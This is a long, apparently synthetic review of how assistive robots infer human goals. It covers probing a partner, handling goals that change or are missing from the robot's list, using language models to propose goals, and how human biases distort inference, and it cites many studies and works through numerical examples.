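The first robot typically guessed the dish correctly within the first third of the session and made its last wrong guess around the middle. A session with Bayesian Delegation took about 30 steps, about half of them the robot's. If all 11 extra steps were the robot's, it wasted about three quarters of its turns.

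The ranking depends partly on how well each method suited the task. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt the information-gain method from driving, and Bayesian Delegation from a setting where partners act at the same time. They chose the weights of their own method by experiment. The adapted information-gain robot often committed early to specific ingredients that the dish turned out not to need. The comparison is good evidence against that way of balancing learning with helping, but weaker evidence against information gain as a measure.

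The simulated cook also made the problem easier than a person would. Ghose and colleagues trained the robot's goal predictor on 300,000 action sequences generated from the same recipe structures that the cook followed. The cook never made a mistake or switched dishes. The robot had the complete list of recipes, and neither partner could wait or repeat an action. Even so, the predictor identified only 84 per cent of held-out sequences correctly, because so many recipes overlap.

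Probing also did better in the two demonstrations with a physical robot and a researcher as the cook. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the probing robot was certain of the dish by step 10 and caused one extra step, while the other three methods caused seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it confused the dish with a similar parfait, fetched strawberries and blueberries, and caused three extra steps, while the others caused eight to ten. The method therefore runs on a real arm, but two sessions with a cook who knew how the robot worked can't show how it would do with strangers.

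### A hider who has to choose a corridor

The same idea works against an opponent. Ghose and colleagues had one wheeled robot search for another, which followed one of several hidden routes and fled whenever it saw the seeker. The seeker knew the possible routes and had a map of where they diverged.

A seeker that chased the hider learned little about where it was going, because the hider kept seeing the seeker and made the same evasive move whatever its route. The probing seeker showed itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the routes split, then slipped out of view and watched which way it went. It caught the hider sooner than the chaser or a seeker that explored at random in all four simulated settings. On real robots, over five trials on each of six routes, the probing seeker needed 27 steps on average, while the random explorer needed 39 more and the chaser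 24 more. A researcher steered the hider along the chosen route, so the trials didn't test how the seeker would do against an opponent who noticed its strategy.

Ghose and colleagues observe that passive watching is enough where decision points are common. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, measured this effect in a simulated crowd. Their robot estimated each person's personality, such as aggressive or shy, from how they moved around others. It chose paths to reduce its total uncertainty about everyone in view, which drew it towards people it knew little about. In a ring-shaped corridor with one other person, probing reduced the prediction error from 3.46 to 1.67. With 100 people, it reduced the error only from 2.13 to 1.85, because the crowd produced plenty of revealing encounters without probing.

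Results were similar when 20 people watched videos of these crowds and tried to judge the personalities of highlighted figures. With five figures on the screen, they were right 79 per cent of the time when the robot probed and 41 per cent when it did not. With 30 figures and no probing, they were right 83 per cent of the time. Probing is therefore most useful in sparse settings, such as a quiet road or a task with one partner.

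### Planning that includes learning

Sadigh and colleagues explicitly added a reward for information to the car's ordinary reward, and a designer had to choose how to weight the two. This is difficult because a bit of information has no fixed value. It is useful only if it changes what the robot does next, and how useful it is depends on the task.

Suppose the robot has to fetch a saucer if the person wants the cup, or a spoon if they want the bowl, and the two goals are equally likely. Before fetching either, it can make a small movement that prompts the person to push left or right. The movement carries a penalty of 1, and the person's push identifies the goal 88 per cent of the time.

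| Cost of fetching the wrong thing | Expected cost of fetching at once | Expected cost of probing first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |

The probe yields 0.47 bits in both cases but is worth making only in the first. An explicit planner that adds a fixed reward per bit and otherwise plans with its current belief would probe in both cases or in neither. A planner that works out what it would do after each possible answer gets both cases right without a preset reward for information.

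Such a planner uses implicit dual control. The name comes from control engineer A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 theory, in which one action can both control a system and reveal information about it. The planner treats its own belief as part of the state. Unlike hindsight optimisation, it considers, for every action, the beliefs it might hold afterwards and the best it could then do with each. It therefore probes only as far as this improves the expected result.

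As with the assistive arm, an exact solution is impractical to compute. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, approximated it with a tree of sampled scenarios. For the first few steps, the tree branches according to what the other person might do, and the robot's belief is updated separately on each branch. After that, the branches continue without further learning, which keeps the tree small. The computer then optimises the robot's actions over the whole tree.

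The tests used simulated driving, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. In one task, the car had to overtake a driver whose attention and preferred lane were unknown. The implicit planner and an explicit planner with a tuned information reward both kept collisions low, but the explicit planner's driving cost was consistently higher. In one trial, the car overtook in six seconds with the implicit planner. With a planner that did not probe, it stayed behind for the full ten-second simulation because it never gathered evidence that the driver would have made room.

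Both kinds of probing took about the same computing time, 0.48 seconds per step with one other road user and about 4 seconds with three. Each simulated step lasted 0.2 seconds, so neither planner ran in real time, though a faster program than the researchers' MATLAB code might do so with one other car. A planner that chooses its probes using a model of people needs that model to be right about their reactions as well as their goals. This test made both easier to predict, because the simulated drivers came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them.

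### Annoyance

People may dislike a robot that tests them. Sadigh and colleagues did not measure whether drivers accepted the nudges. They suggested that an assistive arm could deliberately commit to one object to see whether the user protests. In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, several participants resented an arm that moved without being told to, even though its movements were meant to help. A deliberately wrong movement would probably bother them more.

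Ji and colleagues have some direct evidence that people tolerate probing, but it is weaker than they claim. Twenty students and staff steered a figure through a simulated crowd that contained a probing robot. Afterwards, 80 per cent said that no other figure had behaved unacceptably, which the researchers took as proof that the method keeps people comfortable. However, they had toned the robot down beforehand, the participants did not know that a robot was present, and the question covered every figure in the crowd. They also did not compare the results with those from a crowd in which the robot did not probe. Finally, a dot crossing one's path on a screen is much easier to tolerate than a car doing so on a motorway.

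Probing is less objectionable when the probe is useful in itself. A cook has no reason to mind if the robot fetches a spoon that the dish needs, whatever the robot learns from the cook's next step. People also probe each other. Ji and colleagues asked their participants to find out the personality of another figure by moving around it, and all of them approached it, as the robot did. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted recorded traffic to a model of lane changes in which drivers signal their own intentions and also move to find out the other driver's preferences. For drivers who had to change lanes, the model reduced prediction errors by up to 20 per cent compared with one without such communication. Drivers varied widely in how much they probed. Gentle nudges are thus a familiar part of driving, but people might not accept them from a machine that nudges everyone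 it meets.

### Danger

A car most needs to identify distracted drivers, who are also the least likely to react when it moves towards them. This kind of probe distinguishes them from attentive drivers because they fail to get out of the way, which also creates a risk of collision. Sadigh and colleagues relied on the reward for safe driving to limit that risk, and named safe exploration as an open problem. In Hu and Fisac's tests, avoiding a collision was a heavily weighted preference rather than a strict rule, and the least cautious version of the implicit planner collided in just under 15 per cent of trials.

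A stricter approach is a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *SHARP* (2021) describes one for robots that work around people. The shield uses a set of situations, computed in advance, from which the robot can always avoid a failure, such as a collision, even if the person does the worst possible thing. The robot may do whatever its planner chooses while it stays inside that set. If an action would take it outside, the shield replaces the action with a safe one. The guarantee holds for any planner, including one that probes the person.

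The shield can also block the probes. If it must guard against a driver swerving into the car, the car may rarely be able to nudge towards them. The guarantee also covers only the failures that the designers listed, so a shield against collisions would still allow a nudge that frightens a driver.

### Changing what the robot measures

A probe can also change the state it is meant to detect. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the driver's state stays the same during the encounter, but noted that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car tests them. A nudge might also make a distracted driver look up. The car would then wrongly infer that the driver had been attentive all along, and might expect the same attention a minute later, when the driver is back on the phone. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) makes the general point about vehicles that talk to their drivers,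 explain manoeuvres and prepare them to take over. Such a vehicle helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so findings about attention and trust may not carry over from studies in which the vehicle did less.

Goals can shift in the same way. A cook who is undecided between oatmeal and a parfait may settle on the parfait because the robot put a glass on the counter, and the robot would count this as a correct inference. This does little harm if the cook would be happy with either. It matters more when a person gives up a real preference to avoid arguing with the robot, because the robot would then be confident in its inference and its help would be unwelcome.

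The planner could account for this if its model included the robot's effect on the person's hidden state. Hu and Fisac let that state drift over time but leave its response to the robot's actions to later work.

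## What if the goal changes, or was never on the robot's list?

Most goal-inference methods assume that the person keeps one goal for the whole task and that this goal is on the robot's list. But people often change their minds, and they want things that designers didn't think of. New systems still make both assumptions. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes one that combines an operator's motion commands with their gaze, then applies plain Bayes' rule to a fixed set of candidate goals.

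### Old evidence outweighs new

In the cup-and-bowl example, each push to the left multiplies the odds of the cup by about 7.4, and each push to the right divides them by the same amount. Suppose the person pushes left five times, which brings the odds of the cup to about 22,000 to 1, and then decides on the bowl. The person needs five pushes to the right to bring the odds back to even, and a sixth to make the bowl more likely. After 20 pushes to the left, they would need 21 to the right to make the bowl more likely.

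Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, found the same problem in the belief update of Javdani and colleagues' assistive arm. The logarithm of the odds is a running total of the evidence and can grow without limit, so redirecting the robot takes effort proportional to the effort already put into the first goal.

This lag can make assistance worse than none. In an experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), monkeys steered through a brain implant, and the target jumped to another possible position while they were moving. They succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time with direct control and 67.4 per cent with shared control. When the monkeys changed course late, the program had often already assigned a high probability to the old target, and its corrections could override their steering.

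### Letting the goal switch, or the evidence fade

One remedy is to assume that the person might switch goals at any step. Before each update, the robot moves a little probability from each goal to the others. With two goals, a probability p for the cup and a switching probability Δ, this gives

p′ = (1 − Δ) p + Δ (1 − p)

The robot then applies Bayes' rule to p′ instead of p. If Δ is 0.01, p′ can't exceed 0.99, no matter how long the person has been pushing left. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) uses this rule, extended to any number of goals, for a mobile robot that a person drives remotely.

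Aronson and Short suggest discounting old evidence instead. The robot multiplies the logarithm of each probability by a constant k, between 0 and 1, before adding the new evidence. If k is 0.8, all earlier evidence loses a fifth of its weight at every step. They did not test this with users, but the cup-and-bowl numbers show how both remedies would work:

| Belief update | Pushes right needed after 5 left | Pushes right needed after 20 left | Probability of the cup after 20 left, then 10 straight |
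|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 6 | 21 | over 99.99% |
| Goal may switch (Δ = 0.01) | 3 | 3 | 91% |
| Old evidence discounted (k = 0.8) | 3 | 4 | 74% |

The last column shows that with both remedies, the robot gradually forgets what it had learned while the person pushes straight ahead, which doesn't favor either goal. A designer has to choose between a robot that is slow to accept a change and one that loses track of a person whose movements are ambiguous for a while. The right Δ also depends on how often the robot updates its belief. A value of 0.01 implies that a goal lasts 100 seconds on average at one update a second, but only 3.3 seconds at 30 updates a second.

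### Following a worker from part to part

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applied the switching rule to an assembly task, with a Δ of 0.01 and 30 updates a second. A worker lined up the two halves of each of four electrical connectors, in any order, and the robot had to work out which pair was ready and push it together. The robot tracked the worker's wrist and counted a pair as ready only if the probability of that pair's location stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, so that it would not react to a hand passing by.

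The robot organised its beliefs as a tree. The lower level covered where the worker was reaching, which could be a connector, the supply area or the robot's gripper. The upper level covered whether the worker was working independently or wanted to guide the arm by hand to repair a failed push. When the robot inferred that the worker wanted to guide it, it stopped avoiding their hand and moved towards the hand instead. It then switched to a second tree to check whether the hand was still approaching the gripper, and withdrew if not.

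Ten people used each of four versions six times. The table leaves out a few trials in which participants did not follow the procedure.

| Version | Time | Failed assemblies per trial | Worker's average force | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Felt safety (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works independently, no repairs | 103 s | 1.84 | – | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Worker guides the robot throughout | 64 s | 0 | 9.4 N | 3.0 | 4.3 |
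| One tree | 171 s | 0 | 1.3 N | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Switching trees | 167 s | 0 | 1.0 N | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The full system saved the workers a lot of effort, and they liked it best, but it took 2.6 times as long as guiding the robot by hand, and they felt somewhat less safe. The second tree helped most in trials where the robot wrongly inferred that the worker wanted to guide it. In those trials, it cut the workers' effort from 20.5 joules to 9.3 and their time by 24 seconds. But none of the four versions assumed a fixed goal, so we can't tell from the study how much the switching rule contributed. The workers also changed goals mainly because they had finished one connector and moved on to the next, which is easier to anticipate than a change of mind.

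### Which past actions still count?

Giving older actions less weight doesn't work well in cooking. If someone chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew, the chopping still counts towards the stew, however long ago it happened. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) therefore built a robot that works out which past actions are still relevant.

The robot keeps up to three subsets of the cook's past actions and compares them with a large collection of ways to make each recipe. It infers that the goal has changed only when none of these subsets fits any recipe. It then discards past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest could all belong to one recipe, and adds the newest action. Finally, it plans its own steps to help with the likely dishes and to prompt the cook to take actions that reveal the goal.

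In simulation, a cook began one of 30 recipes and switched once to another, giving 870 ordered pairs. When the cook made no errors, a session averaged 28.7 steps. The main baseline, Recursive Bayesian, allowed for goal switches but used only a short history of actions and did not probe. When the cook kept to one dish, it and the new method both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session. When the cook switched, the new method settled on the right dish sooner and was right more often, even if the cook had a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step.

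The only physical test was a session with one of the researchers, who started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher poured yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and then fetched oatmeal for the parfait. The Recursive Bayesian robot struggled to update its estimate of the goal until the final step. In both the simulation and this session, the new dish was one of the 30 the robot knew. If the dish had been unknown, the robot could have mistaken the change for a switch to the nearest known recipe.

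### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so their probabilities add up to one even if none of them is right. Suppose the person steering the gripper wants a spoon behind it, but the robot's list contains only the cup and the bowl. The person pulls back, which is 6 units worse than the best move for someone who wants the cup and 7 units worse for someone who wants the bowl. With β = 1, the model gives this move a probability of about 1 in 700 if the person wants the cup and 1 in 1,900 if they want the bowl. Both goals explain the move very poorly, but the cup explains it 2.7 times better than the bowl. After five pulls, the robot gives the cup a probability of 99 per cent and pushes forward while the person pulls back.

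*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a real case in which a user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of possible goals included only some tape and a notepad next to the drawer. The robot moved in the right direction at first because the drawer and the notepad were both in front of it. It then inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the notepad, and the user and robot ended up in deadlock.

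With some designs, no command can take the robot to certain unlisted goals. Aronson and Short analysed a simplified robot that moves through open space and uses the person's commands only to update its belief about their goal. It always moves into the region spanned by the listed goals, and the person can't steer it out again. If the list contains only a cup and a bowl, that region is the straight line between them.

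The robot can learn a missing goal from the person. In *SARI* (2022), after six repeated interactions, the robot learned to recognise a new goal and automate the rest of the motion. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot checks whether any goal it knows explains the person's input. If none does, it learns the new one from a few demonstrations. Both methods work for tasks a person does often, but they can't help the first time the person does one.

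### Proposing goals and then testing them

A robot can instead generate new candidate goals while the person acts. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed this as a model of how people infer goals. They tested it with Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled. Any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell was allowed, which left 145 to 807 possibilities.

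Suppose the player puts an I on top of an N and a K. A simple letter model that completes partial words predicts "pink". Then the player puts a T on top of the P. The letter model still predicts "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would not cover the P they need. The program detects this mismatch by inverse planning. At every step, it proposes a few new words and weights each by how well it explains all the moves so far, correcting for how readily the letter model suggests it. It then drops the words with low weights.

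The researchers recruited 100 people, each of whom watched eight of 16 games and could add or remove guesses at each pause. The combined method matched their guesses slightly better than either rival. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, it scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for the letter model alone. Two halves of the human group overlapped with each other by 0.44. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants had added guesses but never removed any. This exclusion may have favoured a method that drops candidates. The game is evidence about how people guess, but it involved no robot.

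Robots can now use language models to propose goals, so a designer no longer has to list the goals or build a word-completion model for each task. The language model can also take the situation into account. Fu and colleagues note that someone who has just picked up a sponge is more likely to clean a plate than to put the sponge in the microwave. Their robot arm queries a language model for many suggestions in parallel, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops when goals suggested only once make up at most 5 per cent of the total.

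Fu and colleagues also limit the damage from a wrong list of goals. They cap every goal's probability at 0.95, so the robot can't become so certain of one goal that it takes 21 pushes to change its estimate. Handing back control when no candidate fits would prevent a deadlock with someone who pulls back towards the spoon. The language model receives the goals the person has rejected before it makes its next suggestions. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system, although their success rate and completion time were about the same as when they steered unaided.

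The quality of the proposed goals depends on how well the language model predicts what people usually want. Fu and colleagues discard any goal that the model suggests only once, which removes many silly suggestions but could also remove an unusual goal that the person has. Language models are also unreliable at testing goals. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was told that someone had stacked block O on block R. Its response identified goals with O on R as a fit but still kept every candidate. Inverse planning would have favoured the goals that needed that move. Extra suggestions do little harm if the robot then tests them against the person's actions, but testing cannot recover a goal that the model never suggested.

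### Combining words with actions

A robot can update its belief about a person's goal from speech the same way it does from actions. Suppose a cook says "something warm", which is four times as likely from someone making oatmeal as from someone making a parfait. The cook then takes out a glass, which is six times as likely for the parfait. If the two dishes started out equally likely, the odds are now 1.5 to 1 for the parfait. Combining the ratios assumes that, for a given goal, the words and actions are independent evidence. That assumption fails if the cook confuses the salt with the sugar, because the cook will ask for the wrong jar and also reach for it, and the robot will treat one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

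In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language*, Ghose and colleagues use a language model to list and score plausible dishes based on the cook's stated preferences and past actions. The robot then looks several steps ahead for actions that would help with those dishes. In their 967 simulated sessions, the robot had no list of dishes, and the cook's recipe took 22.7 steps on average. One of their baselines came from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which describes a program that proposes, removes and ranks goals from conversation alone.

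| Method | Extra steps | Correct top guess | Correct dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Dialogue only | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| Words and actions, no questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| Words and actions, with questions | 3.1–4.1 | 75–79% | 99% |

When the robot asked no questions, the combined method's top guess was barely better than the dialogue-only method's, but the combined method caused about a third as many extra steps. Much of that gain probably came from planning ahead for several possible dishes, which the dialogue-only method did not do. The larger language model was worse at naming the dish when used alone. A robot that knew all 30 recipes and many ways to make each one still had a great advantage, causing only 0.12 extra steps per session without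 asking anything. The simulated cooks were also unusually clear about what they wanted, because the researchers had matched every stated preference to the recipes by hand.

### When to ask

Ghose and colleagues' robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting. On average, it made its last wrong guess in the first 7 per cent of a session, compared with about 60 per cent of the way through without questions. In one physical trial, a participant who wanted "something healthy" was making a salad, and the robot had fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. It asked whether the participant would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer let it help with the salad, apart from one unwanted step of pouring oil.

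However, a rule based only on uncertainty fails when the true goal is missing from the robot's list. In the spoon example, the robot is 99 per cent sure of the cup, so its uncertainty is only about 0.06 bits, and it would not ask. Ghose and colleagues' robot is less prone to this problem because it revises its list of dishes after every action. A robot with a fixed list needs another reason to ask, such as when even the best candidate on its list is a poor match for the person's actions.

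When a robot suspects that the person's goal has changed, a short question such as "Are you still making the salad?" can also help. But the person may not be able to answer. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues give the example of a mason who stops laying bricks when it rains and goes indoors to put up drywall. The machinery is loud and the mason is wearing hearing protection, so the robot has to infer the change from seeing the mason reach for drywall screws.

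## How far wrong does inference go when people are not rational in the assumed way?

A robot can infer the wrong goal even when the true one is among the goals it considers and the person never changes their mind. The noisily rational model treats every human error as a random slip, but many errors are systematic, and the robot will mistake these for evidence about the goal.

| Departure from the model | Example in a shared task | What the robot may infer |
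|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | A cook making stew for six takes the nearest pan, which is too small | They are cooking for one |
| Risk aversion | A worker carries a glass jar the long way round a bench to stay clear of the robot | They are heading for the shelf on the far side |
| Mistaken idea of the controls | A user facing the robot arm forgets that its left is their right | They want the object on the other side |
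| Options they cannot see | A cereal box hides the cup, so someone who wants a drink takes the bowl | They want cereal |

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes several departures from rationality as changes to the usual calculation of an action's value, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. A short-sighted person gives later rewards too little weight, or ignores them after a few steps. Someone under the illusion of control treats the most likely outcome as nearly certain. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a loss-averse person gives bad outcomes extra weight.

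### When only β is wrong

Suppose the person in the cup-and-bowl example wants the cup but pushes right once by mistake. If their true β is 1, this happens 7.8 per cent of the time. The robot starts with even odds, and its belief after the slip depends on the β it assumes. The last two columns show what two of the earlier assistive robots would do next. One helps only when a goal has a probability of at least 0.9, and the other uses hindsight optimisation.

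| Assumed β | Cup | Bowl | Robot with a 0.9 threshold | Hindsight robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% | Waits | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% | Waits | Goes straight |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | Waits | Turns right |
| 5 | 0.005% | 99.995% | Heads for the bowl | Turns right |

The bowl is more probable than the cup in every row. The costs for the two goals are mirror images, so the log odds for the cup are 2β(L − R), where L and R are the numbers of left and right pushes. β affects the size of this number but not its sign. A wrong β therefore does not change which goal ranks higher, but it distorts the robot's confidence, which determines how much the robot helps.

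With a true β of 1, about one in eight people whose first push is to the right wants the cup on the left. A robot that assumes a β of 5 puts the figure at one in 22,000, so it will often drive confidently to the wrong object. If the person then pushes left once to correct the slip, this robot returns to even odds, and after a second push left it is 99.995 per cent sure of the cup. The cap of 0.95 that Fu and colleagues put on every probability would limit these changes in probability. Assuming too low a β slows the inference instead. A robot that assumes 0.1 needs 11 pushes in the same direction to reach a probability of 0.9, whereas one that assumes 1 needs two.

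Random slips tend to cancel out over time. After three moves, there is only a 4.5 per cent chance that someone who wants the cup has pushed right more often than left, so the robot will probably rank the goals correctly whatever β it assumes.

### When the ranking changes

The ranking of the goals can depend on β if they start with unequal probabilities. In the earlier example, where the bowl started with a probability of 0.9, one push to the left raised the cup's probability to only 0.45 with a β of 1. With a β of 5, the same push would raise it to 0.9996. The cup becomes more probable than the bowl when β exceeds about 1.1.

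The most likely goal can also change with β when one goal leaves the person more good options than another. Suppose there is also a jar at the far end of the table, and all three moves bring the hand equally close to it. Someone who wants the jar makes each move a third of the time, whatever their β. With a β of 1, someone who wants the cup moves straight ahead 34.8 per cent of the time, so seeing that move makes the cup very slightly more likely than the jar. With a β of 5, someone who wants the cup moves straight ahead only 7.6 per cent of the time, so the same move makes the jar 4.4 times as likely as the cup.

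Systematic errors are worse because they add up. A user who has left and right reversed and wants the cup on the left will keep pushing right, towards the bowl. After three pushes, a robot that assumes a β of 1 assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to the bowl. Estimating β during the task instead of fixing it in advance would not correct this error, because a lower positive β only delays the wrong conclusion.

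### Can a small error in the model do large damage?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for reward learning. Like inverse optimal control, reward learning infers the weights in a person's reward function from recorded actions. The program picks the weights that make those actions most probable under its model of the person.

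They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one. It is zero when the model matches the behaviour. In the cup-and-bowl example, a model with a β of 5 has a divergence of about 0.84 from a person with a β of 1.

Their first theorem shows that the inferred reward function can be badly wrong even when the assumed model of the person is nearly right. It holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. However small a divergence from the assumed model one allows, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and would be most likely to take exactly the recorded actions, but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by more than half of the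 largest possible squared error.

Hong and colleagues construct such a person by making them unusually likely to take the recorded actions. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people with a high reward parameter prefer high numbers. The robot sees someone choose 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But the person's parameter is near 0, and people with such low parameters are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this barely affects the divergence. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions while nearly identical ones stay improbable.

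Their second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra assumption:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

With plenty of data, the squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2D/c, so halving D halves the limit. D is the average divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the robot's model predicts, taken over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, forms a single hill that curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. The inferred reward is at the top of the hill for the recorded actions, and the true reward is on average at most D below the top. The limit follows because the hill drops by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the top.

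The assumption fails when an action is likely at both ends of a scale but not in the middle. A cook might open the fridge to make a very light meal or a very rich one, but reach for the pasta to make something in between. Hong and colleagues found this kind of failure in a navigation task on a nine-square grid, where moving up was best when the reward parameter was below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

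Simulations in three grid worlds then tested whether ordinary biases behave as the guarantee predicts. An agent could take a risky route to a large reward or stop at a smaller one nearby. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going off course, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never produced large errors.

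A second set of tests used a lunar-landing game in which the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, so the task was close to goal inference. Simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished learning gave similar results. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing, pooled the recordings, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Inference of the pad's position was poor with a model of skilled flying, and it improved steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the imitated behaviour.

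This last test supports the guarantee less than it seems to, because every improvement moved the model straight towards the behaviour that served as the truth. A designer who doesn't know how people really behave can make a model worse by changing it. The researchers warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee when log-concavity fails could get very bad inferences without knowing it.

### Which errors each model tolerates

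Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what kinds of error a model of human behavior can contain and still be certain to recover the right reward given unlimited data. They considered two standards for the right reward. The stricter one requires the inferred reward to rank every possible way of behaving as the true reward does, while the looser one requires only that the two agree on the best way to behave.

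| Assumed model of the person | Errors tolerated under the strict standard | Errors tolerated under the looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Noisily rational, planning for perfect choices later | A wrong β | Any in which the best action remains the most likely in every situation |
| Noisily rational over whole sequences of actions | A wrong amount of randomness | Some others, with no simple description |

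Under the looser standard, how well the noisily rational model does depends on whether the person's errors are slips or biases. A robot that assumes a β of 5 will eventually infer the right best behaviour even if the person's β is 1, because that person still makes the best move most often. More data won't help if the person has left and right reversed, since they then make the worst move most often.

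None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or the dynamics (what each action leads to). A person who plans only a few steps ahead resembles one with a different discount from the one the robot assumes, and a person who misunderstands the controls acts on different dynamics.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then found that even a small error of this kind can cause a large error in the inferred reward. On their scale from 0 to 1 for the difference between reward functions, a tiny error in the discount or dynamics can produce a difference of about 0.5, which they regard as very large. Arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can cause similarly large errors, though their proof of this relies on people who hardly care about the outcome at all, and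 they accept that such cases are unlikely.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who proved that small errors in the discount or dynamics cause proportionally small divergences, and therefore small errors in the reward when log-concavity holds. But the two groups made different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data single out one reward function and measured the average error. Skalse and Abate looked for the worst case among all possible reward functions, including some that produce identical behaviour in the setting where the robot observed the person. Skalse and Abate argue that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function is false in most real cases, and that log-concavity is opaque and mostly unexamined.

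### One goal and a few actions

Both sets of theorems are about learning a reward function, usually from a large amount of data. A robot at a kitchen counter has to infer which of a few goals its partner has after seeing a handful of actions, which is easier in some ways and harder in others.

Inferring a partner's goal in a shared task is easier because the list of possible goals is short. Skalse and Abate pointed out in 2023 that their negative results may not hold if the possible rewards are restricted. If only a single step can earn a reward, the discount no longer affects which behaviour is best. A person who only wants to reach a cup is roughly in this position, provided the effort matters little. A small set of possible moves also helps, because the first theorem of Hong and colleagues relies on infinitely many nearly identical actions.

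Inferring a partner's goal is harder when the robot may never see enough actions for its errors to average out. The divergence between a person's actual behavior and the robot's model is an average, so it gives little weight to rare actions. Suppose that someone who wants the cup pushes right once in 1,000 moves, while the robot's model predicts this once in 100,000. The divergence is only about 0.004. But when the slip happens, the robot's odds that the person wants the bowl instead are 100 times too high, and it has to act on them straight away. For a robot that helps one person with one task, it is therefore worth getting the probabilities of rare mistakes right, even though doing so barely changes the average error.

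### When a known bias helps

A bias does little harm if the robot knows about it. If the robot knows that the user reverses left and right, one push to the right raises the cup's probability to 0.881, the same as a push to the left from a user without the bias.

Chan and colleagues found that a robot can infer a person's reward more accurately when the person has a known bias than when they plan perfectly. They simulated people with one bias each in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the robot the correct model of each person's bias. Every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the robot inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person. The advantage grew as the recordings lengthened from 3 steps to 30, so it should be smaller when a robot sees only a few actions.

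Biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational people, because their behaviour sometimes varies more with what they want. In a simulated merging task, a driver had one of four possible reward functions, so the robot started with 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the robot gained less than 0.01 bits of information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the robot gained about 1 bit.

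When the robot wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its starting belief. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they had not planned far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot inferred that they valued the small reward almost as much as the large one. A cook who grabs the nearest pan without planning ahead can mislead a robot in the same way.

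A rough model of the bias was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. So did assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness, for example that the person discounts later rewards when they actually plan only a few steps ahead.

All these people were simulated, and each had only one bias, while real people have a mixture. Chan and colleagues explain that such tests are difficult with real participants because nobody knows their true reward function. Goal inference is easier to check because an experimenter can tell a participant which object to fetch.

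### Options the person cannot see

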